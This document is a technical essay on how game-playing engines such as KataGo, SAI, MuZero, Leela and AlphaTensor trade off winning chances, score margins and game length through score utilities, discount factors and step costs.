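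A game that ends by resignation has no final score, so KataGo plays its training games to the end. Once the losing side's win rate has stayed below 5% for five turns, the program searches less and records fewer positions, down to one in ten. This gives KataGo some training data from already decided positions, which AlphaGo Zero mostly skipped.

Predicting the score helps KataGo learn, separately from any reward for points. Without the ownership and score targets, training took about 1.65 times as long to reach the same strength. Wu's explanation is that a lost game gives the network little information about its mistake, while the ownership target shows which part of the board it misjudged.

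### The score utility

KataGo's search maximises the sum of two rewards. For a final score difference x, the first is the usual +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. The second is the score utility:

u_score(x) = w · (2/π) · arctan((x − x₀) / b)

Here w is the weight of the score, b is the width of the board (19 at full size) and x₀ is the centre of the curve. The arctangent rises steeply near x₀ and flattens on both sides, so the score utility stays between −w and +w. Wu set w to 0.5 for the first two days of KataGo's main training run and to 0.4 after that.

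At the start of each search, KataGo sets x₀ to its expected score from the current position. During the search, the average total utility replaces Q in the PUCT rule, which is otherwise unchanged.

Suppose KataGo has two winning moves, one that wins by 2 points and one that wins by 12, and the expected score before the move is 7. With w = 0.4 and b = 19, the utilities are:

| | Wins by 2 | Wins by 12 |
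|---|---|---|
| Win/loss reward | 1 | 1 |
| Score utility | −0.066 | +0.066 |
| Total | 0.934 | 1.066 |

The difference of 0.131 is large enough to outweigh a strong prior. Suppose the 2-point move has a prior of 0.40 and the 12-point move has 0.05. KataGo's example configuration, *gtp_example.cfg*, limits a search to 500 visits, and Wu's PUCT constant is 1.1. If the two moves get all the visits and their values otherwise tie, the 12-point move gets about 55 visits without the score utility and about 427 with it.

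KataGo's search can still miss smaller differences. One point near the centre is worth about 0.013, but the move with the lower prior needs a lead of 0.034 to draw level within 500 visits. With an advantage of only one point, it would need about 3,300 visits. KataGo should therefore play fewer slack moves than AlphaGo, but it may still play some that lose only a point or two.

Centring the curve matters when the lead is large. If the two moves win by 52 and 62 points and it is centred on zero, both scores lie on its flat part and their utilities differ by only 0.013. If it is centred on 57, the difference is 0.131 again.

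Later versions of KataGo divide the score utility into a static and a dynamic part. A user in the thread *Board evaluations unbiased by komi* (2022) lists the settings, including staticScoreUtilityFactor and dynamicScoreUtilityFactor, which weight the two parts. Judging by the names, the static curve stays fixed and the dynamic one follows the expected score. Two others, dynamicScoreCenterZeroWeight and dynamicScoreCenterScale, adjust the dynamic curve.

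Suppose a total weight of 0.4 is split into 0.1 for a static curve centred on zero and 0.3 for a dynamic curve, both with the width in Wu's formula. The 12-point win is then worth 0.127 more than the 2-point win, and the 62-point win is worth 0.102 more than the 52-point win. The static curve's contribution is largest in close games and very small once one side is far ahead.

### Why the curve has a limit

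In Gomoto's thread, the user dfan warned that if the bonus for extra points is too large, the engine may risk a won game, trying to win by 1.5 points instead of 0.5 and losing by half a point. The bonus also has to be large enough to distinguish from noise.

The utility formula gives the risk that KataGo would accept if it knew all the probabilities. Suppose a safe move wins by 2 points and x₀ is also 2. A gamble wins by more if it succeeds and loses by 2 if it fails. The table gives the highest chance of failure at which the gamble is still as good as the safe move, for the arctangent and for a straight line with the same slope at the centre:

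| Extra points if the gamble succeeds | Arctangent | Straight line |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.7% | 6.1% |
| 30 | 11.1% | 16.4% |
| 100 | 14.6% | 39.5% |

For small gains, the two rewards are nearly the same. For large gains, the straight line would justify almost any risk, while the arctangent never justifies a risk above about 16% in this example. That limit is still high for an engine whose only goal is to win. The score utility makes KataGo give up some wins whenever it has to choose between a better score and a higher win rate, but not when one move is better for both. Wu tested KataGo with several parts removed one at a time, but did not remove the score utility, so the tests don't show its effect on playing strength.

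Wu added the score utility to make KataGo more useful for analysing human games and for handicap games, in which the weaker player gets a head start. Someone studying a lost game can learn more from an engine that still distinguishes a good endgame move from a slack one.

### Averaging over possible scores

Before the game ends, KataGo has only a distribution of possible scores. It calculates the utility of many of these scores and averages the results, instead of calculating the utility of the average score. The two values differ because utility is not a linear function of the score.

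Suppose White expects to win by 10 points, so x₀ = 10, and has a quiet move that keeps this lead. White can also invade. The invasion has a 10% chance of capturing a huge group and winning by 110, and otherwise White wins by 5. The average margin after the invasion is 15.5 points, which has a score utility of +0.072. Averaging the utilities of the two outcomes gives

0.1 × 0.352 − 0.9 × 0.066 = −0.024

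The quiet move is better because its score utility is zero, which is higher than the invasion's. The invasion looks attractive only if the engine averages the points before computing their utility.

To save time, KataGo estimates this average from a bell curve with the predicted mean and standard deviation, using a lookup table, rather than calculating it from the full predicted distribution. A bell curve is symmetric, so it can't represent a small chance of a huge gain combined with a large chance of a small loss. For the invasion, the bell curve gives about +0.036, which is half the utility of the average score but still positive.

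Searching further can correct this. Some lines of the search tree lead to positions where the group is dead, and others to positions where it has escaped. The predicted score has a much smaller spread in each of these positions, and the average over the tree moves toward −0.024 as the search weights the two outcomes properly.

### Score mean and lead

The expected score in the utility isn't always what a Go player means by being ahead. In *Can We Stop Calling Kata "scoreMean" Points?*, Wu, who posts as lightvector, gives the example of an engine that plays 100 games against itself from a bad position and loses by 20 points on average. It could have played a simple move that loses by about 4, but it chose a complicated one that usually loses by much more and sometimes wins.

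The score mean of this position is −20, the average result of the engine's own games. The lead is −4, because with 4 extra points the engine would have an even chance of winning after the simple move.

The score mean and the lead can even have opposite signs. In Gomoto's thread, the user xela described a game in which a player wins by 50 points if they can kill a large group and loses by 2 if they can't. With a 10% chance of killing it, the player loses nine games out of ten and the lead is about −2, but the score mean is 0.1 × 50 − 0.9 × 2 = +3.2.

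Wu decided to show users the lead but keep the score mean in the utility. He worried that replacing the score mean would undermine the mathematics of adding the score utility to the win/loss reward. An expected utility is an average over the ways the game may end, and the score mean is an average over the same endings. The lead instead describes how the game would stand with a different komi.

### A larger win can take longer

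The score utility doesn't make KataGo finish games sooner, because the number of moves doesn't appear in the formula. If KataGo is 12 points ahead and can gain 10 more by starting a forty-move fight, the score utility is higher if it fights.

In *Leela Zero Score*, Pasqualini, Morandin and colleagues (2022) trained an engine on the score alone. They based it on Leela Zero, an open-source copy of AlphaGo Zero, but had to drop Leela Zero's rules for ending a self-play game early when a player can win by passing. An engine that maximises its score should play on for as long as it can gain points.

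KataGo has a small bias towards passing to end the game when playing on would lead to the same score, separate from the score utility. The example configuration also reduces the search to 40% once KataGo is clearly winning, which saves time but doesn't reduce the number of moves.

The score utility still removes many of the ties between winning moves. In Go, a wasted move usually lets the opponent take points elsewhere, and the lower final margin acts like a penalty for waiting in the wait-or-finish problem. But the tie remains when a wasted move loses no points. For example, White can make a threat that Black has to answer, and if the exchange leaves the score unchanged, it only makes the game longer. Leela's moves-left head instead rewards a shorter game directly.

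Chess has no final score, so KataGo's method doesn't carry over directly. Giving a chess engine a bonus for extra material could lead it to collect pawns when it could give checkmate.

### SAI and win rates under a handicap

Morandin and colleagues found a way to aim for more points while training only on wins and losses. Their engine, SAI, predicts how its win rate would change if it received x bonus points:

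ρ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(m + x)))

Here m is the expected lead in points, including komi, and β measures how certain that lead is. A negative x is a handicap. At x = −m the win rate is 50%, so m means nearly the same thing as KataGo's lead.

A single game shows only who won at one komi, which isn't enough to learn both m and β. SAI therefore starts extra training games from positions in the middle of other games and changes the komi to give both sides an even chance. The network learns the curve from wins and losses at many komi values.

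The curve solves the problem of win rates that are all close to 100%. Suppose β = 1 and two moves have leads of 4.6 and 5.6 points. Their win rates are 99.0% and 99.6%, a difference that the search can easily miss. If SAI evaluates both moves with a hypothetical handicap of 3.5 points, the win rates become 75% and 89%.

Two parameters, λ and μ, control the imagined handicap. λ sets how far the win rate moves toward 50%. At λ = 0 there is no handicap, and at λ = 1 the handicap cancels the whole lead, so the engine plays as if the game were even. μ sets a second, smaller handicap in the same way, and SAI averages the win rates between the two. An earlier paper, *SAI, a Sensible Artificial Intelligence that plays Go* (2018), tested a version of this on a 7 × 7 board, which was too small to show whether SAI could win by larger margins.

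Morandin and colleagues had three strong SAI networks play on a 9 × 9 board against an opponent somewhat stronger than a good amateur. The table shows the results with White, averaged over the three networks. In some tests, SAI used the handicap only when its win rate was above a threshold.

| λ | μ | Threshold | Games won | Average margin in won games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | none | 97.2% | 7.5 |
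| 1 | 0 | none | 96.5% | 16.6 |
| 1 | 0 | 70% | 95.8% | 21.3 |
| 1 | 0.5 | none | 85.2% | 28.9 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 70% | 89.5% | 30.8 |
| 1 | 1 | none | 80.8% | 31.2 |

Against this opponent, SAI could more than double its margin while losing almost no additional games. With the larger handicaps, it lost many more. Against an equal opponent, even the setting λ = 1 and μ = 0 reduced SAI's win rate with Black from 30.0% to 11.5%. With a threshold of 70%, it won 32.0%, so the handicap was harmful mainly when SAI used it before it had a clear advantage.

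An imagined bonus can also help an engine that is losing, when all win rates are close to zero. In one test, the opponent started with two extra stones and White had a komi of 6.5. Two of the strong networks won less than 5% of these games at λ = 0 but 12.0% and 22.5% at λ = 0.5. The third showed no noticeable change, and raising λ to 1 brought no further improvement.

The researchers also measured slack moves directly in 20 games won by a strong Leela Zero network and 20 won by SAI with λ = 1 and μ = 0, all against the same weaker opponent. Two strong amateurs estimated the scores and looked for slack moves without knowing which engine had played. Leela Zero won by an average of 6.3 points and SAI by 16.0. The winner played no slack moves in 11 of Leela Zero's games and in 18 of SAI's.

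Leela Zero and SAI are different engines, so comparing them doesn't by itself show that the imagined handicap caused the gap. But the table supports that explanation, because without the handicap SAI won by only 7.5 points on average, close to Leela Zero's 6.3. Leela Zero won all 200 of its games against this opponent and SAI won 194, so playing for larger margins may have made SAI lose a few games.

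### Training on the score alone

KataGo and SAI both keep the win/loss result as their main training target. Pasqualini and colleagues replaced it with the final score difference in a version of Leela Zero trained on a 9 × 9 board. They divided the difference by 81 to fit the scale from −1 to +1. The search then maximised the expected score. New networks still had to win at least 55% of 400 games against the previous best, so the selection of networks favoured winning.

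After 1.4 million self-play games, the engine was about 1,500 Elo points weaker than SAI was after a similar number. By the Elo formula, it would win about one game in 5,600 against SAI. It also lost 14 of 15 games to Carlo Metta, a strong amateur and one of the researchers, although it had a clear advantage several times.

In those games, the score reward led the engine to try to increase its margin in balanced positions instead of accepting a narrow win, and it lost. It also seemed unable to sacrifice a few stones for a better result later. An engine that maximises its expected score will risk a half-point win whenever the possible gain in points is large enough. A half-point win scores only one point more than a half-point loss, or 0.012 on the engine's scale. In KataGo, the same difference is worth 2 from the win/loss reward, plus a little from the score utility.

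The experiment used a single training run, so other settings might have produced a stronger engine. But a gap of 1,500 Elo is too large to be explained by chance in the test games, and the engine's style of play is consistent with its reward.

A score reward can work much better in other games. *On the Evolution of the MCTS Upper Confidence Bounds for Trees* (2021) compares maximising the score difference with maximising wins in Carcassonne, a tile-laying board game scored by points. Both players used tree search with 400 simulations, and the one that maximised the score difference won 93 of 100 games against the other. One possible reason is that a simulated game provides more information when it returns a score instead of only a winner. The Carcassonne players differed only in the reward that their search used, while Pasqualini and colleagues trained a network on the score over many generations.

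### KataGo against an exact solver

A solver that finds perfect moves can reveal KataGo's remaining mistakes. In *Analysing KATAGO*, Husna and Müller (2025) used Go endgames in which safe stones divide the open areas into separate regions. Their solver analyses each region on its own, then finds the best move on the whole board. The hardest puzzles are 22 problems from Berlekamp and Wolfe's book *Mathematical Go*. In each, White moves first and wins by 0.5 points with perfect play.

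The researchers also used a modified version of these problems with clearer boundaries. They produced easier positions by playing nine of the modified problems out perfectly, and took another set from parts of problem C.11. The table shows how often KataGo's strong network chose a correct move:

| Test set | Positions | Without search | With 100 visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original problems | 22 | 58.2% | 73.6% |
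| Modified problems | 22 | 61.8% | 77.3% |
| Positions from perfect games | 126 | 94.3% | 98.3% |
| Parts of problem C.11 | 371 | 99.6% | 99.7% |

KataGo also played full games against the solver with 500 visits per move. It kept the win in 90.8% of games from the perfect-game positions and in all games from the parts of C.11. The 90.8% is lower than the 98.3% for single moves, as expected, since one mistake in a long endgame can lose the game.

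Searching longer didn't reliably help. The strong network's success rate rose and then fell as the limit increased from 100 to 102,400 visits. In the modified C.11 problem, KataGo began choosing a winning move at around 1,600 visits and later switched to a losing one. In problem C.3, it gave every move a win rate below 40%, including the one that wins. This version of KataGo couldn't solve all the problems in the book, and Spight had doubted in 2019 that any top engine could.

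These failures are errors of judgement, since KataGo rated losing moves above winning ones. If White wins by only 0.5 points with perfect play, any White move that loses a point also loses the game, so the test can't measure how many slack moves KataGo plays when it is 10 points ahead.

One result does show a remaining indifference between winning moves. The solver also calculates each move's "incentive", a measure from combinatorial game theory of how much the move improves the position. Husna and Müller looked at positions where one incentive is higher than all the others. A move with the highest incentive is always correct, but other moves may be correct too. With 100 visits, the strong network chose a correct move in all 345 such positions from C.11, but a move with the highest incentive in only 73.8% of them. In the perfect-game positions, the figures were 97.6% and 85.0%.

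Husna and Müller suggest that KataGo looks for any win instead of learning the small differences between moves. The score utility can't correct this when winning moves lead to the same final score, because it rewards them equally.

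## Discounting and step costs in MuZero and other systems

A discount lowers the value of a win for every ply it takes, so a quick win is worth more than a slow one. MuZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaZero, has a discount factor in both its training target and its search. But DeepMind set it to 1 for chess, shogi and Go, so MuZero values all wins in these games equally, as AlphaZero does.

### MuZero's two settings

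AlphaZero's search needs the rules of the game to work out the position after each move. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) describes how MuZero learns a substitute for the rules. Its network turns the board or screen into a list of numbers, the hidden state. For each possible action, it predicts the next hidden state and the immediate reward. It also predicts a policy and a value from every hidden state, which the tree search uses much as AlphaZero's does.

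The same design works for board games and for 57 Atari video games, but with different settings:

| | Chess, shogi and Go | Atari |
|---|---|---|
| Discount factor γ | 1 | 0.997 |
| Reward | −1, 0 or +1 at the end | Points during the game |
| Value target | Final result | Rewards over 10 steps, then a search value |
| Simulations per search | 800 | 50 |

The general formula for the value target is

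z_t = u_{t+1} + γu_{t+2} + … + γ^(n−1)·u_{t+n} + γ^n·ν_{t+n}

Here u is the reward that the program actually received at each step, and ν is the value that its search found n steps later. Suppose an Atari player scores 10 points on the third of ten steps and nothing on the others, and the search then gives a value of 200. The target is 10 × 0.997² + 200 × 0.997¹⁰ = 204.0. A variant, MuZero Reanalyze, searches old games again with a newer network and uses n = 5.

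In board games, the sum runs to the end of the game, so the target is the final result, as in AlphaZero.

MuZero may be even worse than AlphaZero at distinguishing a checkmate from a slow win. When AlphaZero's search reaches checkmate, it uses the exact result, but MuZero always uses the network's prediction. If the network gives 0.99 to both a checkmate and a slow win, the search has no exact result to break the tie. The search can also continue past the end of the game, where the network should keep predicting the same value.

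MuZero's chess network receives the last 100 board positions, enough to track draws under the fifty-move rule, while its Go and shogi networks receive eight. MuZero matched AlphaZero's strength in chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it in Go. "Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model" doesn't report how long MuZero's won games lasted or give results for board games with γ below 1.

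### What the discount does on Atari

Schrittwieser and colleagues took the discount factor of 0.997 from R2D2, which previously had the best overall results on Atari. They say MuZero needs a more general target because games can be long and give rewards along the way. They do not give slow play in won positions as a reason.

A game in MuZero's Atari tests can last 30 minutes, or 108,000 frames. MuZero chooses an action every fourth frame, so it makes 15 decisions per second and up to 27,000 per game. If a player scores one point per decision, the undiscounted return is 27,000 at the start of a full game and shrinks as time runs out. With γ = 0.997, the discounted return stays close to 1/(1 − γ) = 333 until near the end.

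The discount thus limits how far ahead the program has to predict. At 0.997, a reward loses half its value in about 231 steps, or 15 seconds of play, and a point scored a minute later counts for 7% of its full value. A separate transformation compresses large scores before the network learns to predict them, which changes their scale but not how much they are discounted for delay.

Delay also has a different effect in games where points keep coming, because a program that scores sooner can go on to score more. In chess, checkmate ends the game, so the success of a discount of 0.997 on Atari doesn't show that it would suit chess.

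### The discount inside the search

After each simulation, the value that MuZero adds to a move's average is

G^k = r_{k+1} + γr_{k+2} + … + γ^(l−k−1)·r_l + γ^(l−k)·v^l

Here k is the depth of the position after the move, l is the depth of the new position at the end of the path, v^l is the network's value for that position, and r is the predicted reward at each step. In board games the formula reduces to v^l, apart from the sign. Suppose the path has no rewards and the new position is six steps below the root, with a value of 0.8. The move at the root then gets 0.8 with γ = 1 and 0.8 × 0.997⁵ = 0.788 with γ = 0.997.

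If a chess engine used the discount in training too, v^l would already include the discount for the plies beyond the new position. If a sure win is 40 plies after the root move and the search reaches 5 plies past that move, the new position has a value of 0.997³⁵, and the backup multiplies it by 0.997⁵. The result is 0.997⁴⁰ = 0.887, however deep the search goes.

Discounting only in the search would penalise moves for having been examined more deeply. An AlphaZero-style value head gives every sure win a value of 1, so a line searched for 20 plies would return 0.942 and a line searched for 5 plies would return 0.985, even if both wins are equally far away.

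On Atari, MuZero also rescales the average values to run from 0 to 1, using the lowest and highest values in the tree. If the tree contains values from 290 to 310, a difference of 3 points becomes 0.15, which is large enough to influence the search. This rescaling would usually help less in a won chess position, because the tree also contains blunders that give the win away, and these make the range wide.

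### How much risk a saved ply is worth

A discount sets an exchange rate between speed and the chance of winning. Suppose a line of play wins with probability p after T plies and otherwise draws. Its discounted value is p·γ^T. A quicker line saves k plies but reduces the winning chance by a fraction δ, so its value is p(1 − δ)·γ^(T−k). The quicker line is better if

δ < 1 − γ^k ≈ (1 − γ)·k

The approximation holds when (1 − γ)·k is small. At γ = 0.997, for example, each ply saved is worth about 0.3% of the winning chance. The table shows how strongly the exchange rate depends on γ:

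| γ | Plies until a reward halves | Value of a sure win in 40 plies | Largest relative loss worth accepting to save 100 plies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 69 | 0.669 | 63.4% |
| 0.997 | 231 | 0.887 | 26.0% |
| 0.999 | 693 | 0.961 | 9.5% |
| 0.9999 | 6,931 | 0.996 | 1.0% |
| 0.99999 | 69,314 | 0.9996 | 0.1% |

With MuZero's Atari discount, a chess engine would choose a move that wins at once 90% of the time and draws otherwise over a sure win in 40 plies, because the first has an expected value of 0.90 and the second has a discounted value of 0.887. It would also choose a move with a 95% chance of winning at once and a 5% chance of losing at once over the sure win, since 0.95 − 0.05 is also 0.90.

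Near a certain win, Leela's moves-left bonus is worth 0.0027 per ply at its recent tournament settings, close to the 0.003 per ply from a discount of 0.997. But Leela caps the bonus at about 0.03, so it stops growing after 11 plies. The discount has no cap, so an engine using it could give up a quarter of its winning chances to save 100 plies.

The discount also applies in balanced positions, where Leela's current settings switch the bonus off. In the earlier choice between an expected result of 0.30 in a game that lasts 80 more plies and 0.28 in one that lasts 60, the discounted values at γ = 0.997 are 0.236 and 0.234 if wins and losses take equally long. The engine therefore narrowly prefers the longer game. At γ = 0.996 it would choose the shorter one.

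The same discount rewards the losing side for delaying defeat. A certain loss in 10 plies is worth −0.970 and one in 40 plies is worth −0.887, so the defender prolongs the game.

Self-play mistakes already reduce p for slow wins, and an explicit discount reduces their value further. If the winner has a 0.01% chance of spoiling the win on each ply, the combined factor per ply at γ = 0.997 is 0.9999 × 0.997 = 0.9969. The explicit discount alone reduces the value by 0.3% per ply, about thirty times the actual risk.

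### When a discount only breaks ties

If both sides played perfectly and the engine knew the exact values, any γ between 0 and 1 would keep wins above draws and draws above losses. A draw is worth 0, a forced win in T plies is worth γ^T, and a forced loss in T plies is worth −γ^T. The engine would therefore never give up a forced win for a draw, and it would choose the shortest mate.

Gambles arise because a trained value is an average over uncertain results. In the earlier example, the risky mate in 3 has an undiscounted value of 0.970, while the safer 30-move plan has a value of 0.985 but takes 54 plies longer. Their discounted values are equal at γ ≈ 0.9997, so the engine chooses the risky mate at any lower γ.

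Above such a threshold, the discount only breaks ties between equally likely wins. The general concept is Blackwell optimality, after the mathematician David Blackwell. A strategy is Blackwell optimal if it is optimal for every γ from some threshold up to, but not including, 1.

*Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs* (2023) defines the Blackwell discount factor, γ_bw, as a threshold above which every strategy optimal for the discounted problem is also Blackwell optimal. It proves that this threshold exists in any decision problem with finitely many states and actions.

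The threshold γ_bw can be higher than the discount factor at which the Blackwell-optimal strategy first becomes optimal. In one of the paper's examples, the only Blackwell-optimal action is optimal from γ = 1/2 upwards, but γ_bw is 3/4. A different action can therefore tie with it at γ = 3/4, and a program that solves the problem at that value might choose the wrong action.

*Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) shows that in problems of limited length, a Blackwell-optimal strategy, meaning one that is optimal for every γ between some threshold and 1, is also optimal without a discount. A strategy's return in these problems is a finite sum that changes continuously with γ, so a strategy that is at least as good as every alternative for all γ just below 1 must also be at least as good at 1. The paper also shows that for a finite collection of problems,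 the highest of the individual thresholds works for all of them.

In a board game, a γ very close to 1 gives approximately

E[z·γ^T] ≈ E[z] − (1 − γ)·(W·t_win − L·t_loss)

where W and L are the probabilities of a win and a loss, and t_win and t_loss are the average numbers of plies these results take. The expected result, E[z], comes first. Among strategies with the same expected result, the best one wins sooner and loses later. Draws don't appear in the second term because their reward is zero, whereas Leela's moves-left prediction includes them.

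A Blackwell optimal strategy may not exist when there are infinitely many states. In Strauch's example, stopping in state i gives a reward of 1 − 1/i, and moving on to state i + 1 is better only if the discount γ is greater than 1 − 1/i². A player with γ = 0.99 stops around state 10 and receives 0.90, while one with γ = 0.9999 stops around state 100 and receives 0.99. The best stopping point gets later without limit as γ approaches 1, so no single strategy is optimal for every γ close to 1.

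Chess has finitely many states if each state includes the draw counters and the earlier positions needed for the repetition rule, so a threshold γ_bw exists against any fixed opponent. *A nearly Blackwell-optimal policy gradient method* (2021) notes that γ_bw is generally unknown in reinforcement learning, which makes γ hard to choose. In self-play, the opponent also changes during training, and the threshold may change with it.

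A developer could set γ very close to 1 to avoid trading winning chances for speed, but the preference for speed would then be tiny. Suppose that saving time should never justify a relative loss of 0.1% in winning chances, even over the 512 plies that McGrath and colleagues allowed in training games. Then 1 − γ can be at most about 0.000002, and a mate in 3 would be worth only about 0.0001 more than a mate in 30.

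With the priors of 0.40 and 0.05 from the earlier example, the search would need about 130 million simulations for the quick mate to catch up with the slow one. At AlphaZero's speed of 80,000 positions per second, this would take about 27 minutes. An error of 0.01 in the value of either move would be a hundred times larger than the difference between their values, although errors that affect both moves equally would cancel out.

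A less extreme γ of 0.9999 makes the quick mate worth about 0.005 more. The quick mate would catch up after roughly 50,000 simulations, but an error of 0.01 could still hide its advantage. A network that predicts time separately has to distinguish 5 plies from 59, a much larger difference than the one between 0.9995 and 0.9941.

*Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning* (2021) describes a similar problem with numerical precision. When γ is extremely close to 1, a computer's limited precision may preserve coarser goals, such as the average reward, but lose the finer distinctions that Blackwell optimality makes. The paper therefore recommends a γ at or above the threshold but not too close to 1.

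### Mate scores in conventional engines

Conventional chess engines avoid this problem by reserving a separate range of scores for forced mates. The lecture notes in UC Irvine's *ICS 180, Winter 1999* (1999) explain why engines need different scores for different mates. In the notes' example, White can mate immediately by moving the queen to e7, but all other moves except one also win. White can move the king from d6 to e6 and back while Black's king also moves away and back. After these four plies, the position is unchanged, even though White has made only winning moves.

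The notes solve this by subtracting the number of plies from the score for a win. If a win is worth 1,000, checkmate on the first ply scores 999 and checkmate on the third scores 997. A loss scores −1,000 plus the number of plies, so the losing side prefers to hold out. The notes describe this adjustment as unnecessary for games such as Othello, where each move adds a piece and the board eventually fills up. Without it, the winner might still take longer than necessary, as in Hex.

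Stockfish 8 used the same method with larger numbers. According to code that a user posted in the forum thread *Mate Score*, checkmate is worth 32,000, and being mated scores −32,000 plus the number of plies, so a forced mate in 40 still scores far above an extra queen.

Deducting plies from the score only affects the order of mates. The search has already proved that these mates win, so choosing the shortest is safe, and their scores are whole numbers that differ by 1, so network error cannot change the order. In effect, the engine prioritizes winning over speed, as a Blackwell-optimal strategy does.

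Stored scores need a correction. An engine keeps positions it has already searched in a hash table, because it may reach them again by a different route. Suppose a position lies 4 plies below the root and leads to mate 3 plies later, so its score is 1,000 − 7 = 993. The engine adds back the 4 plies and stores 997. If a later search reaches the same position 2 plies below the root, the engine subtracts 2 and gets 995, the correct score for a mate 5 plies from the root.

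Once an engine has found a forced mate, it can also skip every line that can't contain a shorter one. The Chess Programming Wiki's *Mate Distance Pruning* explains that this adds little playing strength, because the game is already decided, but helps with analysis and mate puzzles.

An AlphaZero-style engine can't adopt these scores unchanged. Suppose its search scores a checkmate after 5 plies as 0.995, while its undiscounted value head gives 0.999 to a winning position where the search has found no mate. The engine would then choose that position over the checkmate. Conventional engines avoid this because no ordinary evaluation can reach the range reserved for mates.

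The method also applies only to mates that the search has found. A contributor called syzygy wrote in *Yet another Mate scores in TT thread* that distance-to-mate scores ensure progress on the board "once mate has been found in the search".

### Ranking results by length

Rewarding speed normally requires someone to decide how much speed is worth. In *Self-Play Learning Without a Reward Metric*, Schmidt, Moran and colleagues (2020) developed a method that only needs outcomes ranked from best to worst: quick wins, slower wins, draws, slow losses and quick losses.

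The reward for a game is the fraction of games from the last five training rounds, with 25 games per round, that had a worse outcome for the same side. A win that beats 80% of those outcomes gets 0.8, or 0.6 on a scale from −1 to +1. The reward for a win in 20 plies therefore falls as the program learns to win faster.

The network can't learn such a changing reward directly. It predicts the probabilities of a win, draw and loss instead, along with the number of plies remaining if the player wins and the number if the player loses. The search adds the plies already played and looks up the current reward for each outcome. For example, if the network predicts a 60% chance of winning in 11 plies, a 35% chance of losing in 14 and a 5% chance of a draw, the value is

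0.60·F(win in 11) + 0.35·F(loss in 14) + 0.05·F(draw)

where F is the current reward function. In training, a lost game affects only the prediction for losses, and a won game only the one for wins. This avoids the mixture of results that can distort a single moves-left prediction.

The method still trades winning chances for speed, but past games set the rate instead of a formula. Suppose half of the last 100 games were wins, and a sure win in 30 plies ranks above 60 of them. A gamble leads either to a win in 10 plies, which ranks above 80, or to a loss, which ranks above only 10. If p is the gamble's chance of winning, the gamble is better when 0.8p + 0.1(1 − p) > 0.6, which requires p to be above 71%. The program would therefore accept a 28% risk of losing to win 20 plies sooner.

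The researchers offer an optional bonus for winning. They treat each game as half of a two-game match in which the players swap sides. A player who wins both games gets 1 point, while a player who wins the match only through a better outcome, such as a quicker win, gets α points. With α = 0.5, the gamble in the example needs an 83% chance of winning to be worthwhile. The bonus reduces the risk, but someone again has to choose a setting, α.

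Two outcomes can also tie again when no recent game's outcome falls between them. If all recent wins took fewer than 30 plies, wins in 40 and 50 plies get the same reward. Random moves in training games help prevent this by keeping the outcomes varied.

### The opposition game

Schmidt and colleagues tested the method on the "opposition game", which is based on chess endings. The board is 3 squares wide and 9 long, and each player has only a king, which starts on that player's back rank. A player wins by reaching the opposite back rank or capturing the other king. The game is a draw if nobody has won after 180 plies. In one position from the paper, one move wins in 11 plies, another wins in 15, and all the others lose.

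They compared four rewards:

- The plain result, as in AlphaZero.
- A hand-tuned reward for the winner that falls in a straight line from 1 at the start of the game to 0 at ply 180.
- The ranking reward.
- The ranking reward with a win bonus, using α = 0.5.

After every round of training, each program played a perfect player twice from each of the nine starting positions, for 18 games in total. The researchers scored all the games with the hand-tuned reward and counted the shortfall as "demerits", where 0 is perfect.

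The programs trained on plain results took time to unlearn moves that let winning positions time out against the perfect player. Even at the end of training, they didn't hold out as long as possible in lost positions, so they never settled at a perfect score of 0 demerits. Both winner and loser showed the indifference to game length expected from an undiscounted target.

The program with the hand-tuned reward learned perfect play quickly, but it trained on the same reward that the test used. The ranking program started with random play because it had no earlier games to compare against. It needed extra time to collect them, then improved quickly. With the win bonus, learning was faster at first but stalled for a while on a plateau. The paper describes a plateau near 5 demerits as a state where the program keeps making moves that preserve the win but delay it until the game times out.

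Each timeout adds about 0.92 demerits if the win should have taken 15 plies. If the program plays both sides of every starting position, it should win nine of the 18 games, so 5 demerits would correspond to five or six missed wins. Winning in 25 plies instead of 15 adds only 0.06, so the demerits mainly measure missed wins and are barely affected by small delays.

The experiment shows that a reward for speed can keep a program from losing wins through delay, at least where the program can learn perfect play. The game is very small, and the researchers left tests on more complex games for future work. In chess, the network would have to estimate the winning chances of two moves much more precisely to avoid the gambles that the ranking reward permits.

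Cohen-Solal's Descent framework also rewards short wins. According to *Learning to Play Stochastic Two-player Perfect-Information Games without Knowledge* (2023), its search follows lines of play to the end of the game and carries back minimax values instead of averages. Descent can replace the plain result with a "reinforcement heuristic", a more detailed score for finished games. The best general heuristics in Cohen-Solal's 2020 study were the game's own score and the depth heuristic, which favours quick wins and slow defeats.

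The network still has to evaluate positions where the outcome is uncertain. If it learns an average of the depth scores, it will again trade some winning chances for speed.

### A cost for every step

Some of AlphaZero's descendants solve problems in which the goal is to use fewer steps. *Discovering faster matrix multiplication algorithms with reinforcement learning* (Fawzi, Balog and colleagues, 2022) describes AlphaTensor, which looks for ways to multiply matrices (tables of numbers) with as few multiplications as possible. It plays a single-player game that starts from a three-dimensional table representing the task. Each move subtracts a simple component from the table, and the game ends when only zeros remain. The finished method uses one multiplication for each move.

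AlphaTensor gets a reward of −1 for every move, so a solution with 47 moves has a return of −47. It found a 47-move solution for multiplying 4 × 4 matrices in arithmetic modulo 2, where the best earlier method needed 49. The value head estimates how many moves remain, so two solutions of different lengths can't have the same value.

The game also has a maximum length. If AlphaTensor hasn't reached zero by then, it gets a further penalty equal to an upper bound on the number of components still needed, which distinguishes near misses from attempts that were far from finishing. With a limit of 60 moves and a bound of 8, a failed game would return −68.

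A step cost also determines how much risk of failure to accept for a shorter solution. With these numbers, attempting a 47-move solution is better on average than taking a certain 49-move solution if the attempt fails less than about 10% of the time. Failure matters less here than in a chess match, because AlphaTensor can try again and keep its best solution.

The number of steps can also stand in for another quantity, such as running time. In *Faster sorting algorithms discovered using deep reinforcement learning*, a program builds a sorting algorithm one instruction at a time. Its reward combines correctness with a penalty for either the number of instructions or the measured running time. The researchers used the number of instructions where it corresponds closely to running time.

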